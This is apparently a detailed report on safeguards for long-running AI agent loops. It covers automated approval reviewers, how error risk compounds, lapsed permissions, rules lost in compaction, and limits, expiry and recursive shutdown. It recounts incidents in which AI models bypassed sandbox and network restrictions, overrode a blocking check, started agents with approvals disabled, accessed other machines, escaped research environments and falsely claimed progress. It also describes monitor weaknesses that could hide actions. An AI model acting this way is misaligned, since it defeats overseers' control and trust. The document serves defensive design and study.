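The right-hand column explains most of the difference. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without a reviewer, so auto mode had almost nothing left to catch. Codex's reviewer prevented about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test therefore measures the underlying models more than the reviewers, and Anthropic itself advises reading it that way. It also left out the safeguards that both companies build into their own browser products, and it covered only prompt injection, not overeager actions.

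Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out, which could change them. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which runs to mid-November, lists further changes to the reviewer but no error rates, so the 5.83% may not describe the current product.

### Whether it can replace a person

The disagreement depends largely on whom the reviewer would replace. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is substantially better than skipping all approvals, but arguably worse than carefully checking every action. By August, it argued that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. Both claims can be true because the average user doesn't check carefully.

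Willison (2026) objects that any agent an attacker might target belongs in a sandbox, regardless of what reviews its actions. A sandbox limits the damage from a bad action that the reviewer allows, whereas a more accurate reviewer only makes such actions rarer. OpenAI takes a similar position. Its Auto-review reviews actions at the boundary of a sandbox, and OpenAI describes it as a complement to good sandbox design. Anthropic recommended isolated environments when it launched auto mode, but Claude Code doesn't require them.

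The security agencies' call for human approval before high-impact actions suggests another limit on automated review. A miss rate of 17% may be acceptable for reversible actions, but not for deleting a company's only backup. The evidence so far suggests that an automated reviewer is a good replacement for a person who approves routine actions out of habit, but a poor one for a careful approver who sees only a few requests for high-impact actions and has enough information to judge them. Consistent with this, Anthropic continued to recommend that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure even as it made auto mode the default.

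### The default settings in late 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as an optional research preview for Team plans. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans. By late November, according to Anthropic, it was the default on every plan for people using a current version in a terminal or VS Code. Administrators can turn it off, and organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start in manual mode.

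Unattended runs started by a script also begin in manual mode. Claude Code then refuses any call that needs approval unless the developer has supplied a rule or program to approve it. A developer who sets up a continuous loop this way therefore has to turn on auto mode, and should decide at the same time what will stop the loop if the reviewing model keeps refusing its actions.

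## Why long-running loops need limits of their own

An approval system that works well on single actions can fail over thousands of them, because a very small chance of error on each action adds up.

### How risk grows with the number of actions

Suppose each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious error that nobody catches. This figure is an assumption, but not an extreme one. In the earlier example with 10,000 actions, 1 in 1,000 was dangerous and the automated reviewer missed 17% of those, which comes to 1.7 in 10,000. If p is the chance of such an error per action and n is the number of actions, the chance of at least one error is:

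risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1 − p is the chance that one action goes well, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n do. The examples below assume 15 tool calls in each turn of OpenClaw's half-hourly heartbeat.

| Actions | Example | Chance of at least one serious error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | One short task | 0.5% |
| 5,000 | The heartbeat for about a week | 39% |
| 35,000 | The heartbeat for about seven weeks | 97% |

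Coding agents can reach these numbers too. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that the model Qwen3-Coder-Next averaged 154 turns per problem on one set of coding tasks. At one action per turn, 32 such problems would take roughly 5,000 actions. Even if errors were ten times rarer, the risk over 35,000 actions would still be about 30%.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but real errors often come in clusters, so fewer runs go wrong but those that do contain more errors. Suppose that 1 run in 100 picks up a bad instruction, after which 1 action in 100 goes wrong, and that the other 99 runs have no errors. The average error rate is still 1 in 10,000 actions. The chance that a run of 5,000 actions contains any error falls from 39% to about 1%, but an affected run contains about 50 errors.

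Safeguards can also fail together, as when two approvers read the same wrong summary. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes how an organisation's safeguards could weaken together over months. Staff grant more exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that never catch anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the volume of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but the same pressure to save time drives them all and so weakens every control.

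The formula also treats the last action as no riskier than the first, but several things can make the risk rise as a run goes on.

### Acceptable steps with an unacceptable result

Each of the online shop's 250 refunds of $40 was within the rules. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice when a series of steps leads to harm. Each test case pairs a harmful goal with steps that look legitimate on their own. Claude Code, running on the Qwen3-Coder model, went along with the attack about 74% of the time. The researchers built these cases to be deceptive, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

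Checking each action before it runs is also harder when the harm depends on the state of the computer. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) gave automated checkers an instruction, the current state of the screen and a proposed action. The best checker classified 79.9% of 324 examples correctly. Accuracy fell substantially on actions from a second set of tasks, in which the researchers kept the user's request but changed the environment to make some ways of completing it unsafe.

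A long-running agent changes its own environment. Deleting a temporary folder is harmless on Monday, but not on Thursday if the agent has since saved the only copy of a report there. A checker that reads only the command would give the same answer on both days.

### Permission that outlives its circumstances

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "authorization decay" for permission that becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous as work proceeds. Suppose a manager gives an agent valid permission to send a supplier the company's sales forecast every week. Six months later the supplier's contract ends, but the loop keeps sending the forecast to the former supplier, exactly as the manager approved.

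An expiry date on the agent's credentials only partly solves this. The credentials may outlast the task or expire halfway through it, and whoever renews them may not know what they were for. According to the same paper, asking for renewed permission too often leads to approval fatigue and broad "remember my approval" permissions.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, observes that an agent can hold a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed, and that usually no mechanism detects this. The problem is easy to miss because nothing breaks. Only 72 of the 435 works the survey covers deal with authority at all.

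*When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) describes a way to look for the problem in an agent's code. The method traces each approval from the user's click to the later checks that rely on it, and records which details of the original action the software kept. For instance, if the software stored the name of the tool but not the folder, an approval to delete files in one folder could later cover deletions in others.

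Nobody seems to know how common such failures are. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) defines a related problem, in which the agent changes after the user has authorised it, and says it hasn't measured how often this happens. It proposes repeating tasks after controlled changes to the agent, then counting how often old permissions persist and how often harmless changes interrupt the work.

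### Instructions lost along the way

Compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary, may have caused Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent to lose the instruction to ask before deleting email. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the summary leaves out the user's restriction and reduces the task to deleting promotional and spam emails.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real sessions between users and coding agents and found that compaction summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to touch, six times more often than descriptions of what to build. On ProgramBench, a coding benchmark, rules disappeared more often as compactions accumulated. Yet benchmark scores barely changed when the researchers forced models with very large context windows to compact early. A developer who tests only whether the agent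 finishes its task could therefore conclude that compaction is harmless.

A model can also give an instruction less weight as the conversation grows, even when the instruction is still in the text. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this from deletion by compaction. Storing restrictions separately from the summary addresses deletion, and *Lost in Context Compaction* found that this preserved over 90% of them. It may not stop the model from neglecting a rule that is still present. *Governance Decay* also describes an attack in which someone supplies text that makes the summary more likely to omit a legitimate rule.

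### Repeated attempts against an obstacle

If an agent keeps attempting a dangerous action and each attempt is independent, Anthropic's 17% miss rate implies a 43% chance that at least one of three attempts gets through, and an 84% chance for ten. These figures may be too high for an agent that repeats the same request, since it will probably get the same answer each time, and too low for an agent that learns from each refusal.

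OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company designed to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox. During limited, monitored use inside the company, this model often looked for a way around those limits.

In one case, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark it was working on told participants to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, and published the result. In another case, it tried to recover other participants' private solutions and bypassed a check that had blocked it, openly telling the user that it was doing so.

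OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour, partly because their design suited models that work for shorter periods. The company also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. It paused access to the model and made several changes:

- It built new evaluations from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and reports that the model then stayed aligned for longer.
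- It added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory, meaning the full sequence of actions, for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.
- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see what the monitor had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited internal access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. The post doesn't include the number of actions the safeguards caught or missed, so an outsider can't calculate a false-negative rate.

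In one low-severity case, the model started a second coding agent with approval prompts turned off, which the task didn't require. In another, it noticed that a resource was missing and logged in to other machines belonging to the same user without good reason. It also tried and failed to reach other employees' machines. In a third, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on a machine, and the command did nothing only because it timed out. "Low severity" fits the damage done, but the last command could have done much more if it hadn't timed out, so a rating based on possible harm would put it higher.

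Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing a candid account. He objects that the fixes mostly catch bad attempts without changing the model's tendency to make them. He doubts that forgetfulness was the real cause, since a model that looks for a way out of its sandbox is putting its goal ahead of its instructions. He also points out that OpenAI didn't explain why its earlier safeguards detected the problem only afterwards.

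The criticism is a little too strong, because OpenAI retrained the model as well as monitoring it. But the company hasn't published how often the model attempted unwanted actions before and after the training, so Mowshowitz's main point still stands. A monitor that catches most attempts offers less protection as the number of attempts grows.

### Errors carried forward in memory

Mistakes made in a single task usually end with it, but a long-running loop can save them and carry them into later runs. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) found a way this could happen in the January 2026 version of OpenClaw. The agent's background checks, called heartbeat turns, ran in the same session as the user's conversations. If the agent read a false claim on a web page during one of these checks, the claim entered the shared session, and the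 agent could later write it to long-term memory. The user might never have seen the page or the turn in which the agent read it.

A fix proposed in February removes heartbeat turns from the record when they produced nothing to report. The researchers argue that this does not solve the wider problem, because other material from background turns still enters the same session.

Files can also carry errors forward. Carlucci and colleagues describe how later agents work from the code, tests and documentation that earlier agents wrote. If an agent consistently makes the same mistake, it may write tests that pass when the mistake is present. They derived this risk from a model of how such companies work and haven't shown that it has happened.

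### Mistaking stagnation for progress

If a loop stops only when it meets its goal, someone or something has to judge whether it is making progress. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested who or what should make that judgment. They had an agent repeatedly edit a sign-up website to get more people to sign up. After each change, a simulator on an isolated network, which the agent couldn't reach, measured how many simulated users signed up.

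The researchers compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change, testing each in three runs of six cycles. One relied on the agent's own claim. Another used a stronger model that read the files, the changes and its own past verdicts. The third checked the simulator and kept a change only if sign-ups had risen. Their main measure, the progress mirage rate, is the share of accepted changes that didn't increase sign-ups.

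| Who decides | Changes accepted, out of 6 | Progress mirage rate | Best sign-up count | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 6.0 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 3.0 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The external check | 2.7 | 0% by definition | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the changes either didn't help or did harm. In one run that relied on its claims, sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 over three cycles, then fell to 91 over the next three as the agent added plausible features such as a customer testimonial. The stronger model was more critical, but it also rejected 37.5% of the real improvements.

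External checking prevented these losses because it undid every change that reduced sign-ups. It worked almost as well when the agent learned only whether a change had passed, without the sign-up figures (a final count of 110.0 instead of 113.0). On a second task, where the requirements were visible in the files, the stronger model made no such mistakes. An outside measurement therefore matters most when the agent's output contains no evidence of whether it succeeded.

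This was a small pilot with one agent model and a simulator that responded to only four features of the website. Park and Choi also changed their measure after registering a draft plan. The draft counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect, and by that definition all three methods scored 0%. They disclosed the change, and counting harmful edits as failures makes sense, but the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight. The external check also rewarded the agent for removing email verification, which raises sign-ups but may let in fake ones.

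The experiment followed a real case in which a loop ran a consumer website for six weeks. The loop approved all 57 cycles it evaluated, while measures such as visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. It detected that it was stagnating but carried on, because it classed each new analysis of the problem as progress. Such a loop may do no direct harm, but each useless cycle adds actions to the risk calculation.

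### Evidence that agents wait for people

All this assumes that agents keep going, but Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents of Chaos* that they often didn't. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts and shell access, as well as heartbeats and scheduled tasks that they could have used to work through a long project by themselves. They rarely or never did so without explicit instructions. Instead, they asked people what to do next, even when told to act autonomously.

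The scheduling features were unreliable at first, which could explain some of this, but the pattern continued after the researchers installed a partial fix.

Even when agents started loops at a person's request, they could leave them running. When a researcher asked an agent to keep a file's timestamp up to date and watch for changes, it created two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. In another test, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages. They kept doing so for at least nine days, and one scheduled a task to check for new messages indefinitely. The exchange used only about 60,000 tokens, less than 1% of what Qwen3-Coder-Next used on an average coding problem, but designers should worry that neither agent had any reason to stop.

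Part of this finding may be out of date because the agents ran on older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. By July, OpenAI was describing a model that kept going where its predecessors had stopped, so it would be unwise to rely on an agent to stop when it meets an obstacle. But that model was working on a task someone had given it, so its persistence doesn't show that newer agents schedule new work for themselves. Testing whether they do would require repeating the February study with current models.

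The answer matters less for a standing loop, because the timer starts each turn whether or not the model would have continued on its own.

### When the right intervention comes too late

People can still stop a loop that goes wrong if they find out in time. Carlucci and colleagues studied this by applying safety methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to a generic AI company whose coding agents can change the company's own systems. In one method, analysts list every command that a person or system can give, then work out how harm could follow if each one is missing, mistaken or badly timed.

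An order to shut down an agent is the clearest example. Even if the safety team is right to give the order and the software carries it out correctly, it fails if the harmful change has already happened. The order may come too late because the team needed someone's authorisation to act or because the warning was waiting in a queue. Other automated systems may already have picked up the agent's output. Shutting down the agent may also leave its background processes running, as could happen with the two scripts in *Agents of Chaos*.

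The analysis uses a delay of about 30 minutes between the end of an interaction and human review, a figure from OpenAI's description of its earlier monitoring. At an assumed rate of one tool call every ten seconds, an agent can make another 180 calls in that time. The delay is longer for a harmful action early in a long run, because the 30 minutes begin only when the interaction ends. At the same rate, a six-hour run would make 2,160 calls before the 30 minutes began. OpenAI's newer monitor can pause a running session, which should shorten the delay if the monitor detects the problem.

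It can also be unclear who has the authority to intervene. In the published safety frameworks, Carlucci and colleagues found a named role that could approve temporary deployment before a full audit, but no named role that could pause or restrict a model. They worked from public documents, so companies may have assigned this authority internally. They also didn't estimate how likely any of these failures are, so their analysis is best read as a list of things to check.

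Under one proposal, reviewers must be able to detect and stop a safety-relevant action faster than the agent can complete it. Where they can't, the software should slow the agent down or hold back its output until they catch up.

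## Setting limits on a standing loop

A designer can set most of a loop's limits before it first runs. For example, a hypothetical agent checks every night for newer versions of the outside software a company's product relies on, and proposes updates for engineers to review. The table lists this agent's limits in the order a designer would set them, and all its figures are assumptions.

| Limit | Setting for the nightly agent |
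|---|---|
| Purpose and owner | Propose updates to outside software; one named engineer owns the loop |
| Permitted actions | Read the code, test updates in a sandbox and keep up to five proposals open; no right to merge them into the product |
| Run length | Two hours |
| Calls | 400 a run |
| Spending | $40 a run |
| Agents at once | Three, including sub-agents |
| Expiry | 14 days, unless the owner renews |
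| Stop conditions | Work finished, budget used up, no progress, or repeated refusals |
| Shutdown | One command that also stops sub-agents and background processes |

### Purpose, owner and permitted actions

A written purpose gives the person who renews the loop something to check it against. "Keep our software healthy" would cover almost anything, whereas "Propose updates to the libraries in this list" is narrow enough that an engineer would notice if the agent had started rewriting the login page. The loop's owner needs the authority to pause it without asking anyone. If the owner leaves the company, the next run shouldn't start until someone else takes over.

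The permitted actions probably matter more than any numerical limit. An agent that can't merge its own proposals can't put a bad update into the product, however many calls it makes. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit its own limits or schedule, or start another standing loop. Opening a proposal still carries some risk, because many companies automatically test each proposed change, and the tests run the new library's code. Those tests should run where there are no passwords to steal.

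The limit of five open proposals makes the agent's pace depend on how quickly the engineers review. If they review nothing for two weeks, the agent opens five proposals and then waits. If they clear the list every day, it can open as many as 70 in the same period. In both cases, no more than five proposals are open at once, so the engineers never face a backlog of 40 that they would be tempted to approve without reading.

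### Time, calls and money

The two-hour limit has to cover the whole run, including any work the agent delegates. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on running large computer systems, explains how to do this by having each server pass the remaining time to the next one it calls. If a server allows 30 seconds for a request and uses 7 before calling a second server, the second gets 23. Likewise, a sub-agent that starts 90 minutes into the nightly run gets 30 minutes. With a fresh two-hour limit, it could keep working for 90 minutes after the main agent's deadline.

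Limits on calls can fail when several layers of software each keep their own count. In Google's example, a database is overloaded and three layers above it each make up to four attempts. Every attempt at the top causes up to four in the middle, and each of those causes up to four at the bottom:

4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts

Each layer has respected its own limit of four. A single budget of ten attempts, shared by all three layers, would allow only ten.

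tianpan.co (2026), an engineering blog, applies this to agents, where the layers might be the library that contacts a service, a gateway in front of it and the agent's own loop. The post recommends at most two or three retries of any operation across all the layers together. For the nightly agent, the software should count attempts at the lowest layer. If it counted only the agent's own tool calls, and two layers below could each make four attempts, 400 calls could become 6,400.

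Google also advises against retrying errors that will never succeed. A refusal from an approval gate belongs in that category.

A spending limit needs to fit the particular loop, because normal spending varies so much. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 of agent computing a day. According to Fortune (2026), researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. A company-wide limit high enough for the heaviest users would not stop a loop that normally costs $40 a night from starting to cost $1,000.

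The software should check the budget before each call to the model, since the bill only arrives afterwards. It's also sensible to reserve some of the budget for a written handover, so the engineers can see what the agent had finished when its work budget ran out. The nightly agent, for example, could have $36 for its work and $4 for the handover.

### Limits on sub-agents

An agent that can start other agents can get around limits that apply to each agent separately. Suppose every agent gets its own 400 calls and can start five sub-agents. The main agent, its five sub-agents and their 25 sub-agents could then make 12,400 calls in total. If all 31 agents share the main agent's budget, the total stays at 400.

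A population cap limits how many agents can exist at once, which keeps the activity small enough for someone to follow. An agent could still start hundreds of sub-agents one after another, so the shared budget remains necessary. Each sub-agent also needs a time limit, after which it stops automatically. The limit does little good if the sub-agent can extend it or start a replacement just before it expires.

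These controls address a recognised concern, though public evidence does not show that it is common. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines failures including populations of agents that replicate and take over shared infrastructure.

### Expiry, renewal and the AgentBound design

An expiry date creates a practical problem. If the loop's credentials last 14 days, anyone who steals them can use them for up to 14 days, but if they last only an hour, someone has to be awake every night to issue new ones.

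Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a system called AgentBound that separates the lasting grant from the permission to act. It works like this:

1. The owner signs a standing delegation. This grant identifies the agent and sets the widest scope it may ever have, how often it runs and a fixed expiry date.
2. At the start of each cycle, the software checks that the grant is still valid and fetches the owner's current rules.
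3. The software then creates a short-lived permission for that cycle alone. The permission has its own expiry, a scope no wider than the grant's and a fingerprint of the rules in force.
4. Before each action, the software consults the permission, the owner's rules and a description of the action from the site where it would take effect. The strictest answer wins.
5. The software saves a signed receipt, so that an auditor can later work out why it allowed or refused the action.

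The agent can't use the standing delegation itself to act and needs a separate permission for each cycle. A stolen permission soon expires, and the owner can prevent further cycles by revoking the delegation. If the owner tightens the rules on Tuesday afternoon, that night's run follows the new rules without anyone having to reauthorise the agent.

In the paper's example of a receipt, an advertising agent has permission to launch a campaign, but the owner's rules require a review, so the launch needs human approval. That approval can't authorize anything outside the agent's permission.

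So far AgentBound is mostly a proposal. Kaul and colleagues set out the design, the rules for combining the three answers and a plan for a benchmark. They leave the test results to a later release, so they don't yet show whether a working system stops harmful actions or how much it slows an agent down. The guarantees hold only if every action passes through the system and nobody compromises the system or its signing keys. AgentBound doesn't try to detect prompt injection, so an agent that an attacker has tricked could still do anything its permission and the rules allow.

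When a loop fetches the latest rules for each cycle, a change that loosens them by mistake also takes effect the same night, a drawback the paper doesn't discuss at length. A company could require a second person to confirm any change that loosens the rules. A loop can also comply with current rules after its purpose has ended. The loop that kept sending sales forecasts to a former supplier would pass the checks every week unless somebody had written a rule about the contract. It would stop when its grant expired if the person deciding whether to renew it asked whether the supplier still needed the forecast.

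### Stop conditions and the "Bounded Loops" result

A loop should usually stop because it has finished its work. The agent's own report is poor evidence of that, as Park and Choi's experiment with the sign-up website showed, but many systems rely on it. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites an agent framework that DeepSeek released in August 2026. According to its documentation, the agent itself declares when the work is complete. The framework limits the number of rounds but not yet the tokens, cost or time. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Hu Wei, 2026) found that 42 of 70 open-source agent projects used a plain loop, in which the model decides whether to retry and nothing in the structure limits how often.

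A bounded loop, as Bhardwaj and colleagues define it, combines an agent with an independent completion check and a budget declared in advance. The agent can't modify the check, which examines the finished work without reading the agent's account of it. After each attempt, the software stops the loop if the work passes, if the check can't give a verdict, or if there has been no progress for a set number of attempts. Otherwise the agent tries again until its attempts run out.

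A single loop of this kind clearly ends, but a chain of loops might not if a later step can send work back to an earlier one. Suppose the nightly agent chooses an update, adapts the code and then runs the tests. If the tests fail, it may have to go back and choose a different update. Going back restores the attempts for the steps it has to repeat, since they would otherwise have none left. If this keeps happening, the limits might never stop the agent.

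Bhardwaj and colleagues solve this with a global repair budget, which is one count of how often the whole run may go back. The software never resets it. If R is the number of repair rounds allowed and m₁, m₂ and so on are the attempts allowed at each step, then:

total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + …)

With three steps of four attempts each and two repair rounds, the limit is 3 × 12 = 36 attempts. The owner can work this out before the run starts. (The steps here follow one another, so their attempts add up. In Google's example the layers sat inside one another, which is why the attempts multiplied.)

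The proof relies on the repair budget being global. If each step had its own repair count and going back restored it, two steps could return work to each other forever. Separate counts that the software never restored would also guarantee termination, but a global budget is the easiest to check.

The count also has to survive a crash, so the researchers' software reads it from a saved log. When they removed that feature to see whether their tests would detect the change, the test run never ended.

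The proof has two conditions that matter in practice. Each attempt must end, so any command that could hang needs its own time limit. No approval can be pending, because a budget can't make a person answer. A loop that stops as the proof predicts may still not have finished its work. One of the researchers' own loops used up all its attempts because the agent program was returning nothing.

In all 13 test runs, the software stopped after the predicted number of attempts. When a loop had a limit of ten attempts and a rule to stop after three without progress, a worker that achieved nothing stopped after three. The tests used a scripted program in place of the agent, so they confirm little beyond the software's ability to count attempts.

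How far to trust a loop's "finished" status depends on its completion check. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 checks in their own catalogue of loops that could pass without examining what they were supposed to. For example, an agent could satisfy some of them by deleting the file in question. After repairs, the checks accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work, but the researchers had used the same set to guide the repairs. When they damaged the work in new ways, the checks wrongly accepted 23.3%. This second result is the better guide to how a new check might perform.

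They also found that six of the limits they had declared in their own project were not enforced. A designer should therefore trigger each limit on purpose before relying on it, for instance by setting the budget to $1 and checking that the run stops.

Repeated refusals should also end the run and alert the owner. Claude Code's auto mode no longer ends unattended runs for this reason, so the developer may have to build that in. A run should also end if the agent tries to change its own limits or its completion check. The software in *Bounded Loops* ends the run when the agent alters a protected file.

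### A shutdown that reaches everything

Stopping an agent can leave its background processes running, so a designer needs a recursive shutdown, which stops the agent and everything it started, directly or indirectly. Google recommends a similar practice for ordinary servers, where cancelling a request also cancels all the smaller requests it caused.

For a standing loop, the order matters:

1. Revoke the standing grant, so that the timer can't start another cycle.
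2. Block the creation of new sub-agents, which could otherwise appear faster than the software stops them.
3. Stop every agent in the run and withdraw its permissions.
4. Stop background scripts, and delete any scheduled tasks the agents created.
5. Cancel calls that are waiting in a queue or for approval.
6. Check that nothing is still running.

The software can only do this if it has kept a list of every agent and what started it. Background scripts are harder to track, because an agent can start one with an ordinary shell command. It's safer to run the whole loop inside a container and shut it down by deleting the container. Lifespans provide some backup, since an agent that the shutdown misses will still lose its permission when its lifespan ends.

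An organisation can recursively shut down only the agents it controls. If its agent has passed a job to a supplier's agent, the organisation can cancel the credentials it issued and call the supplier, but the supplier has to stop the work. Reid and colleagues describe this as a loss of "unilateral reach" once several organisations share an environment. A designer who needs a dependable off switch therefore has a good reason not to let a standing loop hand work to outside agents.

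### Stricter limits for more harmful loops

A loop that can make payments needs stricter limits than one that only checks the weather. The scale below combines the principles described so far. It isn't a published standard, and its review periods are suggestions.

| What the loop can do | Renewal | Actions while unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Read data that isn't sensitive | Automatic, if routine checks pass | Reads and reports |
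| Write or change things that someone can restore | A person renews it every few weeks | Acts within its budgets |
| Cause irreversible harm | A person renews it often | Prepares actions but doesn't execute them |

Automatic renewal needs conditions, because otherwise the loop would never expire. The software could check that the loop's owner still works at the company, that spending looks normal and that somebody has opened a recent report. If nobody has read the reports for two months, the loop should probably end even if it does no harm.

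As with a shell, the most harmful thing a loop could do determines its row, even if its actual job is harmless.

Loops in the bottom row can still do most of their work at night. A payment agent could match invoices, find errors and draft the transfers, leaving an employee to approve the exact amounts in the morning. This delays each payment by a few hours, but a mistake made overnight stays a draft until someone has looked at it.

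If a loop needs approval and nobody is awake, it should save the exact action, finish any work that doesn't depend on the answer, and end the run. When someone approves the action, the software checks that the circumstances haven't changed before executing it. If the standing grant has expired, the owner has to renew it first. The loop should also record that it has already requested approval, because one that runs every half hour and makes a new request each time would leave 16 copies after eight hours.

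Some requests can't wait. Suppose the nightly agent finds a serious security hole in a library and an update that would close it. The agent isn't allowed to merge the update, but it can open a proposal and wake the engineer on call. If the engineer doesn't answer, the hole stays open until morning. The company could reduce this risk by deciding beforehand on a reversible emergency measure, such as switching off the affected feature. Letting the agent merge any update it judges urgent would be a bad solution, because an attacker could make a malicious update look urgent.

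### What the nightly agent can do before renewal

The settings in the first table put a ceiling on what can happen before the owner has to look at the loop again:

- 14 runs × 400 calls = 5,600 calls
- 14 runs × $40 = $560

These totals hold only if the agent runs once a night and retries and sub-agents count towards the budget. After a crash, the agent must restart with only what is left of its budget. If it crashed twice every night and got a fresh budget each time, it could make 16,800 calls.

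At the error rate assumed earlier, there would still be a 43% chance of at least one serious uncaught error in 5,600 calls, so the ban on merging matters more than the call limit.

The ceilings may also be far above normal use. If a typical night takes 100 calls, two weeks take about 1,400. A separate limit of 2,000 calls for the whole period would catch a loop that had become four times as active.

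Shortly before the 14 days end, the owner should get a reminder that includes how many proposals engineers accepted and rejected. If they rejected most of them, it may be best to let the loop expire. Because the loop fails closed, all updates, including security updates, stop if the owner is on holiday and nobody renews it. Naming a deputy owner is a better remedy for this than setting a longer expiry.

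### How OpenAI and Anthropic paused their own models

In 2026, AI companies had to stop whole categories of agent activity at once. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then found that Astra, a model it was still developing, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without a person guiding it. OpenAI described its response in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and *Path to Astra* (all 2026).

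| When | What OpenAI stopped | What resumed |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Use of its most advanced models in research clusters, where a run could execute code or reach the internet | A restricted way to execute code came back fairly quickly, and OpenAI reviewed other work case by case |
| 7 August | Internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules | Some met the rules by 18 August, but a "significant number" of workloads were still paused |
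| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release | This training resumed after two weeks |
| Announced 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | This restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September |
| Around 20 September | Training of its most capable models | Reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October |

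The September pause followed another escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments before resuming training. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training with internet access barred.

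OpenAI's rule for pausing suspicious activity is a useful model for smaller organisations. The company's August statement sets a goal of raising an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring detects a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to confirm that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The two periods can add up to an hour, so the rule doesn't replace limits on what the agent can do.

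These accounts come mostly from OpenAI itself, and outside evaluators' findings were mixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but as of 22 October they hadn't verified the fixes.

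Anthropic, by contrast, said in mid-August that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, however, Anthropic published an account of its own pauses, so the two companies may have differed less in practice than in their public statements.

OpenAI's new safeguards can also interrupt its customers' loops. The company warned in September that its monitoring of Astra might mistakenly pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but for developers using the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops. Many schedulers automatically restart a task that ends unexpectedly, which would undo the stop within seconds. A loop built on such a model should remain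 stopped until its owner intervenes.

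## Balancing protection against usefulness, and testing the result

Every approval gate and loop limit imposes some burden, even when the agent does nothing wrong. People tend to switch off controls they find too burdensome, so a designer needs to measure that burden as well as the harm a control prevents.

### What the controls cost

Reviewers' time limits how much an agent can usefully produce. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study of 25,264 pull requests that agents produced between May and July 2025. In 78.9% of cases, one developer did all the reviewing and fixing. This was still usual in small projects with more than 30 agent pull requests, so heavier use of agents mostly gave the same person more to review.

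Waiting for an approver can take longer than the review itself. OpenAI reports that Auto-review stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often than manual mode, but its figures don't measure how long those stops last. An approver who answers in ten seconds causes much less delay than one who is in a meeting.

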